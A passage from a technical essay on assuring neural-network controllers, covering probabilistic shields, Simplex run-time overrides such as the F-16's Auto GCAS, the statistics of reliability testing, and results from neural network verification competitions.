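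Tests also go out of date. A network that passed its tests with good brakes may crash with worn ones, and the test report may not mention brakes. With the proof, engineers at least know to monitor the braking parameter b. Because the proof's dependence on the plant is easier to see, it may look more fragile than a tested system that depends on the same brakes.

The open problems listed in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* include obtaining a reliable model and maintaining guarantees as the world changes. Updating the shield automatically partly addresses these problems. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with unknown transition probabilities, estimate them while the controller learns, and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. But they assume that the environment stays the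 same, and that an engineer already knows its states and which transitions are possible. Their method counts every transition observed so far, so after a change of brakes, data from the old brakes would still affect the estimates.

Safety can conflict with learning. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the controller never collects the data that might show it is acceptable. An optimistic shield allows the action, but the true risk may be 30%.

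### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Any safety proof has to assume something about the plant. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if nothing is known about a plant in advance, no controller can be certified as safe on it. Researchers can choose which assumption to make, and some are easier to satisfy or check than others.

Robust shielding, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces each exact transition probability with an interval. A program tries every action in every state many times in a simulator and counts the outcomes. A standard statistical method turns the counts into intervals, with 95% confidence that every interval contains its true probability. The program then calculates the lowest achievable risk as before, but assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If the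 intervals are right, every controller that the shield permits stays within the risk limit. In the braking example, this would mean using b = 4 while the data allowed anything from 4 to 8, and a higher value once more tests had narrowed the range.

The method therefore assumes that the simulator behaves like the real plant, instead of assuming that the probabilities are known. If the simulated brakes achieve a deceleration of 8 m/s², 20,000 samples will give a narrow interval around 8 m/s², regardless of how the real brakes perform.

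The proof also needs either a complete list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each of them. Otherwise, a transition missing from the samples might still be possible. This matters most for rare disasters. A one-in-a-million event will be absent from 20,000 samples about 98% of the time. Ruling out such an event with 95% confidence takes at least three million samples for a single state and action.

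The team tested the method on six small simulated problems, which involved managing a media-streaming buffer, crossing a 15 × 15 grid that contains bombs, and playing Pacman. The largest model used for a shield had 4,950 states. The robust shields met their risk limits, and with more samples their rewards approached those of a shield that knew the exact probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when there were few samples. With too few samples, the robust method could not produce a shield for one version of Pacman, because the intervals were too wide to guarantee anything.

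The experiments are weaker evidence of safety than the theorem. The team measured safety over 15 episodes at a time and averaged the results over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 6%, but one of the limits was 1%. The method also needs many samples. The bomb grid has 225 cells and 5 actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each cell-action pair requires 22.5 million samples. A grid of 10¹⁰ states with two actions would require 4 × 10¹⁴, which would take about 13 years at a million samples a second.

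### A learned critic instead of a model

*PROSH*, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues posted in October 2025, computes its shield without transition probabilities or a simulator. It trains a second network, called a cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost the controller can achieve after each action. The controller starts each episode with a budget of expected cost. When its proposed actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

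Here the critic's accuracy takes the place of the plant model. If the critic's estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, the expected cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, a common value, an error of 0.1 adds up to 20 to the bound. For scale, the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. Δ is also the largest error over all states and actions, including those that the controller has never tried. Engineers can measure a car's braking on a test track, but they can't measure Δ without already knowing the true costs. The team cites results showing that the error shrinks to zero under certain conditions, such as enough exploration of a small set of states. These results do not give its size for a particular network on a particular day.

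The bound also covers only the average cost. Another result shows that the shield does not rule out the best controller, but it applies only when each action has exactly one possible outcome.

The experiments used six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots. In two tasks, a robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit, and *PROSH* stayed under the cost limit throughout. In two others, a robot had to circle inside a boundary, and *PROSH* stayed under the limit after a few steps of training. In the two hardest, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. The only other method that was consistently safe on these two tasks earned very little reward. *PROSH* may be a good way to reduce accidents during training, but its formal bound guarantees little unless someone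 can show that the critic is accurate.

### A bounded error and a safe start

Vignola and colleagues use a model but do not require it to be exact. Their method, published in May 2026, samples plausible versions of the plant's dynamics and looks for a controller that keeps the expected cost within a slightly tightened limit on all of them. If the sample is large enough, at least one version is probably close to the real dynamics, and the tightened limit allows for the remaining difference. As data come in, the method narrows the range of plausible versions and can permit less cautious behaviour.

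An engineer has to supply both a rough model with a known bound on its error and an initial controller that is safe for every plant within that bound. For the braking car, this means knowing that b lies between 4 and 8 and starting with the 60 m rule. These demands are more realistic than knowing b exactly, but someone still has to justify the lower end of the range.

The theorem applies when the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a measure of uncertainty. It bounds the expected cost in every episode, with high probability. The number of versions of the model it requires can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the simulations used 30. On two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the controller stayed within its cost limit throughout training and performed almost as well as possible. A controller that used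 only the average prediction broke the limit in both. The main runs used a fast sampling method that the theorem does not cover, but a method closer to the theory also recorded no violations.

The team then tried the idea on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, with a controller that acted 60 times a second. They first collected 25,000 readings from the real car under a safe but slow controller. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the new controller improved on the old one and kept the energy lost in collisions within a limit that allowed minor contact with the tyres.

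For the car, the team replaced the Gaussian process, which becomes too slow as data accumulate, with five neural networks. They describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. The race car's record is therefore test evidence, and it is the only evidence any of these three methods has so far produced on a physical machine.

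## What overrides and testing can establish

Engineers can limit what a learned controller does even when they cannot prove anything about it. The general method is run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the running system and switches from the untrusted controller to a trusted fallback while recovery is still possible. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. A learned controller poses the same problem because it may perform well even though nobody has verified it.

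### How the switch works

A Simplex system repeats the same cycle at every time step:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a plant model to predict the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes control.

Step 3 has to look beyond the next state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The switching condition for the braking car therefore uses the full stopping distance, vt + v²/2b, and the fallback is to brake hard.

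A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from it. When the system is in a recoverable state, any action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. If an action fails the check, the fallback takes over while it can still keep the system safe. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so it still holds after retraining.

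For step 3, engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, which leaves little to compute in operation but becomes intractable for complex systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as with the car at rest or the aircraft circling. Simulating one recovery takes much less computation than mapping every state, so this avoids much of the exponential growth that limits shields. However, noise and model errors affect the prediction more the further ahead it extends.

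With the simulation approach, checks during operation can replace a proof even for the fallback, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The monitor accepts a plan from the fallback only if it passes the check. If the fallback later fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In a case study with simulated F-16s, neural networks provably prevented collisions even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

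More often, the fallback is a simple design that engineers already understand. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a second one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. Run-time assurance also has a published standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269. Its first version followed the Simplex architecture, and the second also allows other kinds of filter. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using an override as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

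### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has overridden F-16 pilots, who act as the main controller, since 2014. It continually predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at 5g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In the rescue of the student pilot in May 2016, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

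Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system. Their counts include only successes, so they don't show how often it failed to prevent a crash or intervened unnecessarily.

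The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots therefore dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted. If a network were in control instead of a pilot, its operators might still switch off an override they found annoying.

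### What an override depends on

An override needs a fallback that the system can reach from every state the override allows. A car can usually stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. But hazards can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. If separate overrides handle the two threats in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground and then enter the forbidden airspace. An integrated override could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

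The monitor also needs reliable sensors. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. With a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not intervene when a supporting subsystem has failed. This prevents the override from causing a crash but leaves the pilot unprotected. A car's override has a harder task because engineers cannot map pedestrians in advance, as they can mountains. The monitor has to detect them as they appear, often with another neural network.

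Finally, engineers have to choose the switching point. A large buffer allows for errors in the model, but it also interrupts the main controller more often. The right size depends on how much harm a late or unnecessary switch would do. A lift door should reopen at the slightest doubt, because a false alarm only delays passengers. Repeated switching near the boundary can also wear out machinery and jolt passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the switching rule afresh for each system, so an override still requires some of the modelling that a proof does.

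### How much testing is enough

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which drops below 5% once λn exceeds 3. After n failure-free hours, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3/n per hour.

Commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 aircraft flying day and night, it would take 34 years.

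*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that no statistical technique avoids this problem. One technique they considered was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the reliability required for flight, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running tests faster than real time helps with a system that receives one input a day, but much less with a flight controller, which handles ten or more every second. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be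 scientifically justified.

Road accidents are more common than the failures that aviation rules address, so cars need less testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they were at least as safe as American drivers. The table applies the 3/n rule to their figures.

| What testers want to show | Benchmark rate | Failure-free testing needed |
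|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than with human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| No more reported injuries | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| No more reported crashes | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The aviation requirement | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. With one death the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below the benchmark, would take about 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method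 for zero to ten fatal crashes. A better distribution changes the required distances, but deaths are still too rare to count in a short trial.

### Larger fleets, simulation and prior evidence

One reply is to use more cars. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks and called widespread deployment "the true test". Waymo's large fleet had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

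This is close to 275 million miles, but the calculation also assumes no deaths and an unchanging system. Waymo has repeatedly updated its software and chooses where its cars operate. The evidence on ordinary crashes is much stronger. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But most of this evidence became available only after the public had started using the cars, so it could not have justified the original decision to deploy them.

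Simulation can provide the hours before deployment. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Today, 10,000 simulators running at 100 times real-time speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But they would measure the controller's failure rate only in the simulator, which, like a proof, depends on a model of the plant. Simulation also missed failures in the neural networks of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system.

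Testers can also focus on the situations where they expect failures. Suppose that a controller can fail only in one kind of emergency, which occurs once in a million hours. To show an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they need to show only that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such emergencies. About 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure are enough. This requires far less testing, but the testers have to know how often the emergency occurs and be right that the controller is safe the rest of the time.

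*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) automates part of the search. The method runs a trained policy many times, calculates a cautious and a lenient estimate of the region where it is safe, and generates new training situations in the gap between the two, where safety is most in doubt. The guarantee assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, but also list differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safe RL.

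Prior evidence can further reduce the testing needed. If design reviews and analysis have made engineers 90% sure that a controller has no dangerous faults, then after n failure-free hours its expected failure rate is at most about 0.04/n, whatever the failure rate of a faulty controller. Reaching an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes about 40 million hours, which is far less than 3 billion but still about 4,500 years. Someone also has to justify the 90%, which is hard for a neural network because nobody can review its parameters line by line. A proof about even part of the network's behaviour could help.

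### Adding an override to the calculation

An override helps more, because an accident then requires two failures. If the network makes a dangerous mistake λ times an hour and the override fails to correct a fraction q of these mistakes, the system fails at a rate of

λ × q per hour.

If q is 10⁻⁵, a network rate of only 10⁻⁴ is enough to bring the system to 10⁻⁹. Showing that the network meets this rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten copies can complete in about four months. Showing that q is 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would take 300,000 dangerous situations without a failure. Engineers can stage these situations in a simulator or, because the override is small, rely partly on a proof. Retraining the network changes its rate λ, so the team has to repeat the 30,000 hours even though the proof about the override still holds.

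The calculation works only if q is the override's failure rate in the situations where the network fails, which may be much higher than its average. Butler and Finelli discuss this problem for systems that take a majority vote of three separately written programs. If each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour if the failures are independent, but could fail as often as 10⁻² times an hour if they are not. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

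An override has an advantage over a second copy of the learned component because it does a simpler job in a different way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors because copies of a learned component tend to share its faults. *GURU* (2026) describes a similar approach in nuclear power, where engineers use different designs to guard against a software fault common to every copy.

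Different designs can still share a cause of failure. If the network and the monitor use the same camera, glare can blind both. They may also share a wrong assumption, such as that the brakes always achieve 8 m/s². A network trained in a simulator with that figure may drive too fast on a wet road, and an override built on it will then brake too late. If shared causes account for just 1% of the network's mistakes and λ is 10⁻⁴, the system fails at least 10⁻⁶ times an hour, 1,000 times the target, however well the override handles the other mistakes. Engineers would again need about 3 billion hours of testing to show that shared causes are rare enough.

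### A rule for deploying a policy

DEPLOY-RL, the method by Jang and colleagues, combines a targeted search with a fallback. It simulates sensor noise, delays and drift, and scores each run on how often the policy breaks its limits, how bad the worst outcomes are and how quickly the policy recovers. A run that scores below 0.8 out of 1 counts as a failure. The search uses most of its runs to test conditions near the boundary between passing and failing, particularly those likely to occur in service. It took about 152 runs, compared with 185 for the most efficient alternative.

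A neural network then estimates the policy's failure rate from these results, and the method adds a margin based on how far the network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies. The method approves the policy if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains. It approved or rejected 88.6% of policies. Without the option to abstain, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 16.4%.

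The guarantee requires fresh test scenarios for calibration. When 30% of the operating conditions differed from the tested mix, 19.4% of approvals were wrong, almost twice the nominal 10% limit. Regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%. The theorem limits only the chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved. If the method approved only one policy in five, half of the approved ones could be unsafe without exceeding the 10% limit. The measured 4.4% is a share of the approved policies, so it is better than the theorem guarantees, but it comes entirely from simulation.

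A 5% failure rate is also far easier to test than 10⁻⁹, since about 60 failure-free runs are enough to show it. That rate may suit a paper mill, where the experiment's limits were on the paper's weight and moisture. In the same comparison, the conventional controllers had higher wrong-approval rates, 11.2% for robust model predictive control and 22.3% for a simpler feedback controller. The fallback in the experiments was a more cautious version of the robust model predictive controller, so it was not necessarily safer than an approved policy.

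## How large a network can be verified

A proof about a network could supply some of the evidence that testing can't. The usual objection is network size. Some useful networks are too large to verify, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to which ones.

### On, off or undecided

Verifiers mostly handle networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs z if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 if it is not (the unit is "off"). If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a range of inputs.

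Over a range of inputs, however, some units are on for some and off for others. An exact search may have to try both states of each undecided unit, which makes up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 units each, enough for about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes verification as NP-complete and slow. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what NP-complete means. It takes random logic formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables and turns each one into a small network that can produce a certain output only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every formula of this kind, which most computer scientists believe no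 algorithm can do. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how hard any particular network is to verify. Three tools solved all 100 formulas in the benchmark.

### A network with two units

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

a = ReLU(x), c = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − 2c

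The output y is 0 when x is negative, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the specification says y must never exceed 0.6. The network meets it, but a verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

The crudest method computes the range of values in each layer from the ranges in the layer before. With a between 0 and 1 and c between 0 and 0.5, it gives an upper bound of 1 for y. This is twice the true maximum because the method allows a to be 1 while c is 0, but a is 1 only when x is 1, and then c is 0.5.

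Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by bounding each unit with a straight line. On this range, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and c is never below (x − 0.5)/4, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

That is closer but still above 0.6, so the verifier considers the two states of a separately. If a is off, then x is at most 0, c is off too, and y is 0. If a is on, it equals x, c is at least (x − 0.5)/2, and y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases meet the specification, which completes the proof without a split on c. This method, called branch and bound, splits cases to tighten the bounds and drops a branch as soon as its bounds meet the specification.

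In a deeper network, loose bounds make later bounds looser. Suppose a unit in the next layer switches on when y exceeds 0.6. The unit is always off, but a verifier that has only the bound of 0.75 must treat it as undecided, which adds further error to the next layer's bounds. The bounds also depend on the range of inputs. If x had to lie between 0.1 and 0.3, a would always be on and c always off, and the bounds would be exact without any split. For the same reason, a small enough set of inputs can leave few units undecided even in a very large network.

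The best tools now combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and developers keep making them faster. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the problem already proved safe, can cut running time by more than half when verifying stability. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups in two verifiers from looking ahead before choosing which unit to split. In the worst case, though, each extra undecided unit doubles the work, so a verifier that is twice as fast can handle only one more unit in the same time.

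### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for a whole benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. In 2025, seven tools competed on computers of equal cost. There were 25 benchmarks, and the tools' developers voted 16 of them into the regular track.

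The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95%. That rate is inflated because 1,080 of the instances came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers. All 124 unsettled instances involved images. The table gives the winner's results on nine benchmarks from both tracks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
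| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
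| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Another tool, NNV, reported more proofs on CIFAR-100, but a slightly different rule for accepting counterexamples contradicted 19 of them.

The competition counts a counterexample as a success, which makes sense for comparing tools but not for judging whether a network can be assured. The tool solved 96% of the traffic-sign instances without proving any network safe. On the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which has the most inputs, it refuted the property every time.

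### Why parameter count misleads

VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance and left more than a third of the transformer instances unresolved. The transformers contain more complicated operations than on-off units. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample, so the remaining instances are harder than average. The VGG16 instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528, and when only one value can change, most of the network's units may stay fixed as on or off.

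The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the inputs instead of the units. In a small enough box of inputs, most units are either on throughout or off throughout. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of cells in a shield's grid. Cutting each input's range in half gives four boxes for two inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for 3,072. This helps explain why five of the seven tools settled every lattice network, the largest of which has 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

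Verifiers have also become much faster on networks with few inputs. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance.

Proofs about images usually cover very small sets of inputs. For the vision transformers, each colour value in a picture may change by one step out of 255. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of MetaRoom's 100 instances, but a robot crossing a room moves its camera much further than these proofs cover.

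Some properties are difficult to verify even for tiny networks. The drone benchmark concerns stability across whole regions of states, and its network has to include a model of how the drone moves. The network has only 275 parameters, but α,β-CROWN was the only tool that solved any instances. Another benchmark contains safety certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for simple control tasks. A certificate has to hold for every state in a bounded region. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, NeuralSAT ten and NNV three.

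Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing its outputs. On a benchmark that includes these rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of instances, and the next best tool settled 35%.

### What changed in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second. Stony Brook's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. Building a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years of specialist programming, so a lack of good tools is becoming a weaker reason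 not to verify networks.

A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple came ninth, ahead of four others, although one of those had a bug that invalidated its counterexamples. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. Its developer wanted to find out how much a practitioner could verify without special expertise or a large computer.

The competition also adopted a new specification language. The old one could not describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network, so benchmark designers had to build such properties into the network itself. For example, Airbus wanted to check that its braking-distance network's output rises when its input rises.

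In a 2026 benchmark that makes it possible to isolate the effect of size, a larger network was harder to verify. The benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stay correctly labelled when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, the tool timed out on 658 of 10,000 pictures. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool timed out on 1,433 pictures and could certify only 60.3%.

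Accuracy falls further when engineers train for larger changes. For changes of up to 8/255, the narrower network labels only 57.2% of pictures correctly, and the tool can certify 35.5%. The tool times out on 1.3%, and the wider version does no worse. Verification is easier, but the network makes too many mistakes for most safety-critical uses. The Airbus engineers faced a similar trade-off with braking distance.

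### Controllers in a loop

VNN-COMP mostly tests open-loop properties, while a separate event, ARCH-COMP, covers closed-loop ones. To check a closed-loop property, a tool starts with a set of possible initial states, bounds the actions the network could take, and uses the plant's equations to bound the states that could follow. It then feeds those states back into the network and repeats the calculation for every control step.

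Each step can add some error. If the tool overestimates the width of the set by 1% per step, the computed set is about 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500. A stable plant helps because it pulls nearby states together, but the tool has to keep its error from growing faster than the plant shrinks the set.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. No controller in the benchmarks had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table gives six examples.

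| Task | Hidden units | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 100 | 50 | Proved in under 4 seconds |
| Steer a simple vehicle to a target | 500 | 50 | Proved in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 192 | 50 | Proved by two tools, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Drive a robot around an obstacle | 128 | 30 | Proved, with large differences between controllers |
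| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 512 | 40 | Unsolved |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Up to 1,000 | 500 | Proved only for a smaller set of initial states |

At least one tool settled each benchmark except the last two, though the tools could settle an aircraft collision-avoidance task only with the pilot's response fixed in advance. Some of the results were counterexamples, which showed that an aeroplane controller and one of two double-pendulum controllers violate their specifications.

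The successful proofs apply only to narrow conditions. In the car-following task, the initial speed of each car is known to within 0.2 m/s, and the proof covers the next five seconds. The car in front brakes at about 2 m/s², a quarter of the full braking in the earlier stopping-distance example, so the proof does not cover an emergency stop. For the pole on a cart, the tool CORA had to shrink the initial range of all four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

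The docking controller is the clearest case of verification being difficult mainly for reasons other than the network. Its two hidden layers of 256 units are small by VNN-COMP's standards, and the spacecraft's equations are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. One tool, JuliaReach, could prove the property after the range of initial speeds was halved.

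Engineers used RL to train the docking controller and both controllers for the obstacle-avoiding robot. The robot's two controllers are the same size, but the training of one allowed for uncertainty in the robot's state. CORA verified that controller in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds, about 180 times as long. JuliaReach could verify only the one whose training allowed for uncertainty. To make an RL controller easier to verify, changing the training may help more than shrinking the network.

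The set of solved instances barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks. Closed-loop verification therefore seems to be advancing slowly, at least on these benchmarks.

### How fielded networks compare

CERN's cooling-tower network has roughly 280 parameters, about as many as the drone benchmark, so size was not the obstacle to verifying it. The Airbus braking-distance network was also small enough to analyse on a laptop.

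The RL controllers for four-legged robots and fusion plasma fall in between. They read joint angles or magnetic measurements, so they have far fewer inputs than a controller that reads camera images, and they may not need large networks. The docking controller has about as many parameters as the vision transformers, roughly 68,000, but it has four inputs instead of thousands. Verifying a single pass through a network like this is realistic.

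Verifying the closed loop, meaning the network together with the system it controls, is harder than verifying the network alone. A controller that acts 1,000 times a second takes as many steps in half a second as the cart-and-pole controller takes in its entire task. The verification tool would also need equations for feet slipping on rough ground or for a turbulent plasma, which are much more complicated than those for a pole on a cart. A faster neural network verifier would not provide those equations.

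Size is an obstacle to verifying networks that drive from camera images. A one-megapixel colour image has 3 million values, about 1,000 times as many as an image in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN left a third of instances undecided. A car has several cameras and must interpret a sequence of images, so the number of inputs is larger still. Researchers have had to simplify even the benchmarks. The competition's version of the object detector YOLO replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of its 72 instances, each of which tests only whether the network still detects an object after bounded changes to one image.

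An override that uses distance and speed has only a few inputs, even in a car whose main network is far too large to verify. If engineers used a network for such an override, current tools could probably verify it, but not the perception network that supplies the distance.

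## Why learned perception lacks a formal specification

An override that uses distance and speed needs measurements of both, which in a car often come from a camera and a neural network. "No collision" is easy to specify in terms of positions and speeds. If d is the distance to the nearest pedestrian, d must stay above zero. But the network receives an array of pixel values instead of d, and nobody has a formula for determining which arrays show a pedestrian.

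Every array of numbers between 0 and 255 is technically an image. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that few of these arrays make sense and that no one can describe which. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of these would need its own definition in pixels.

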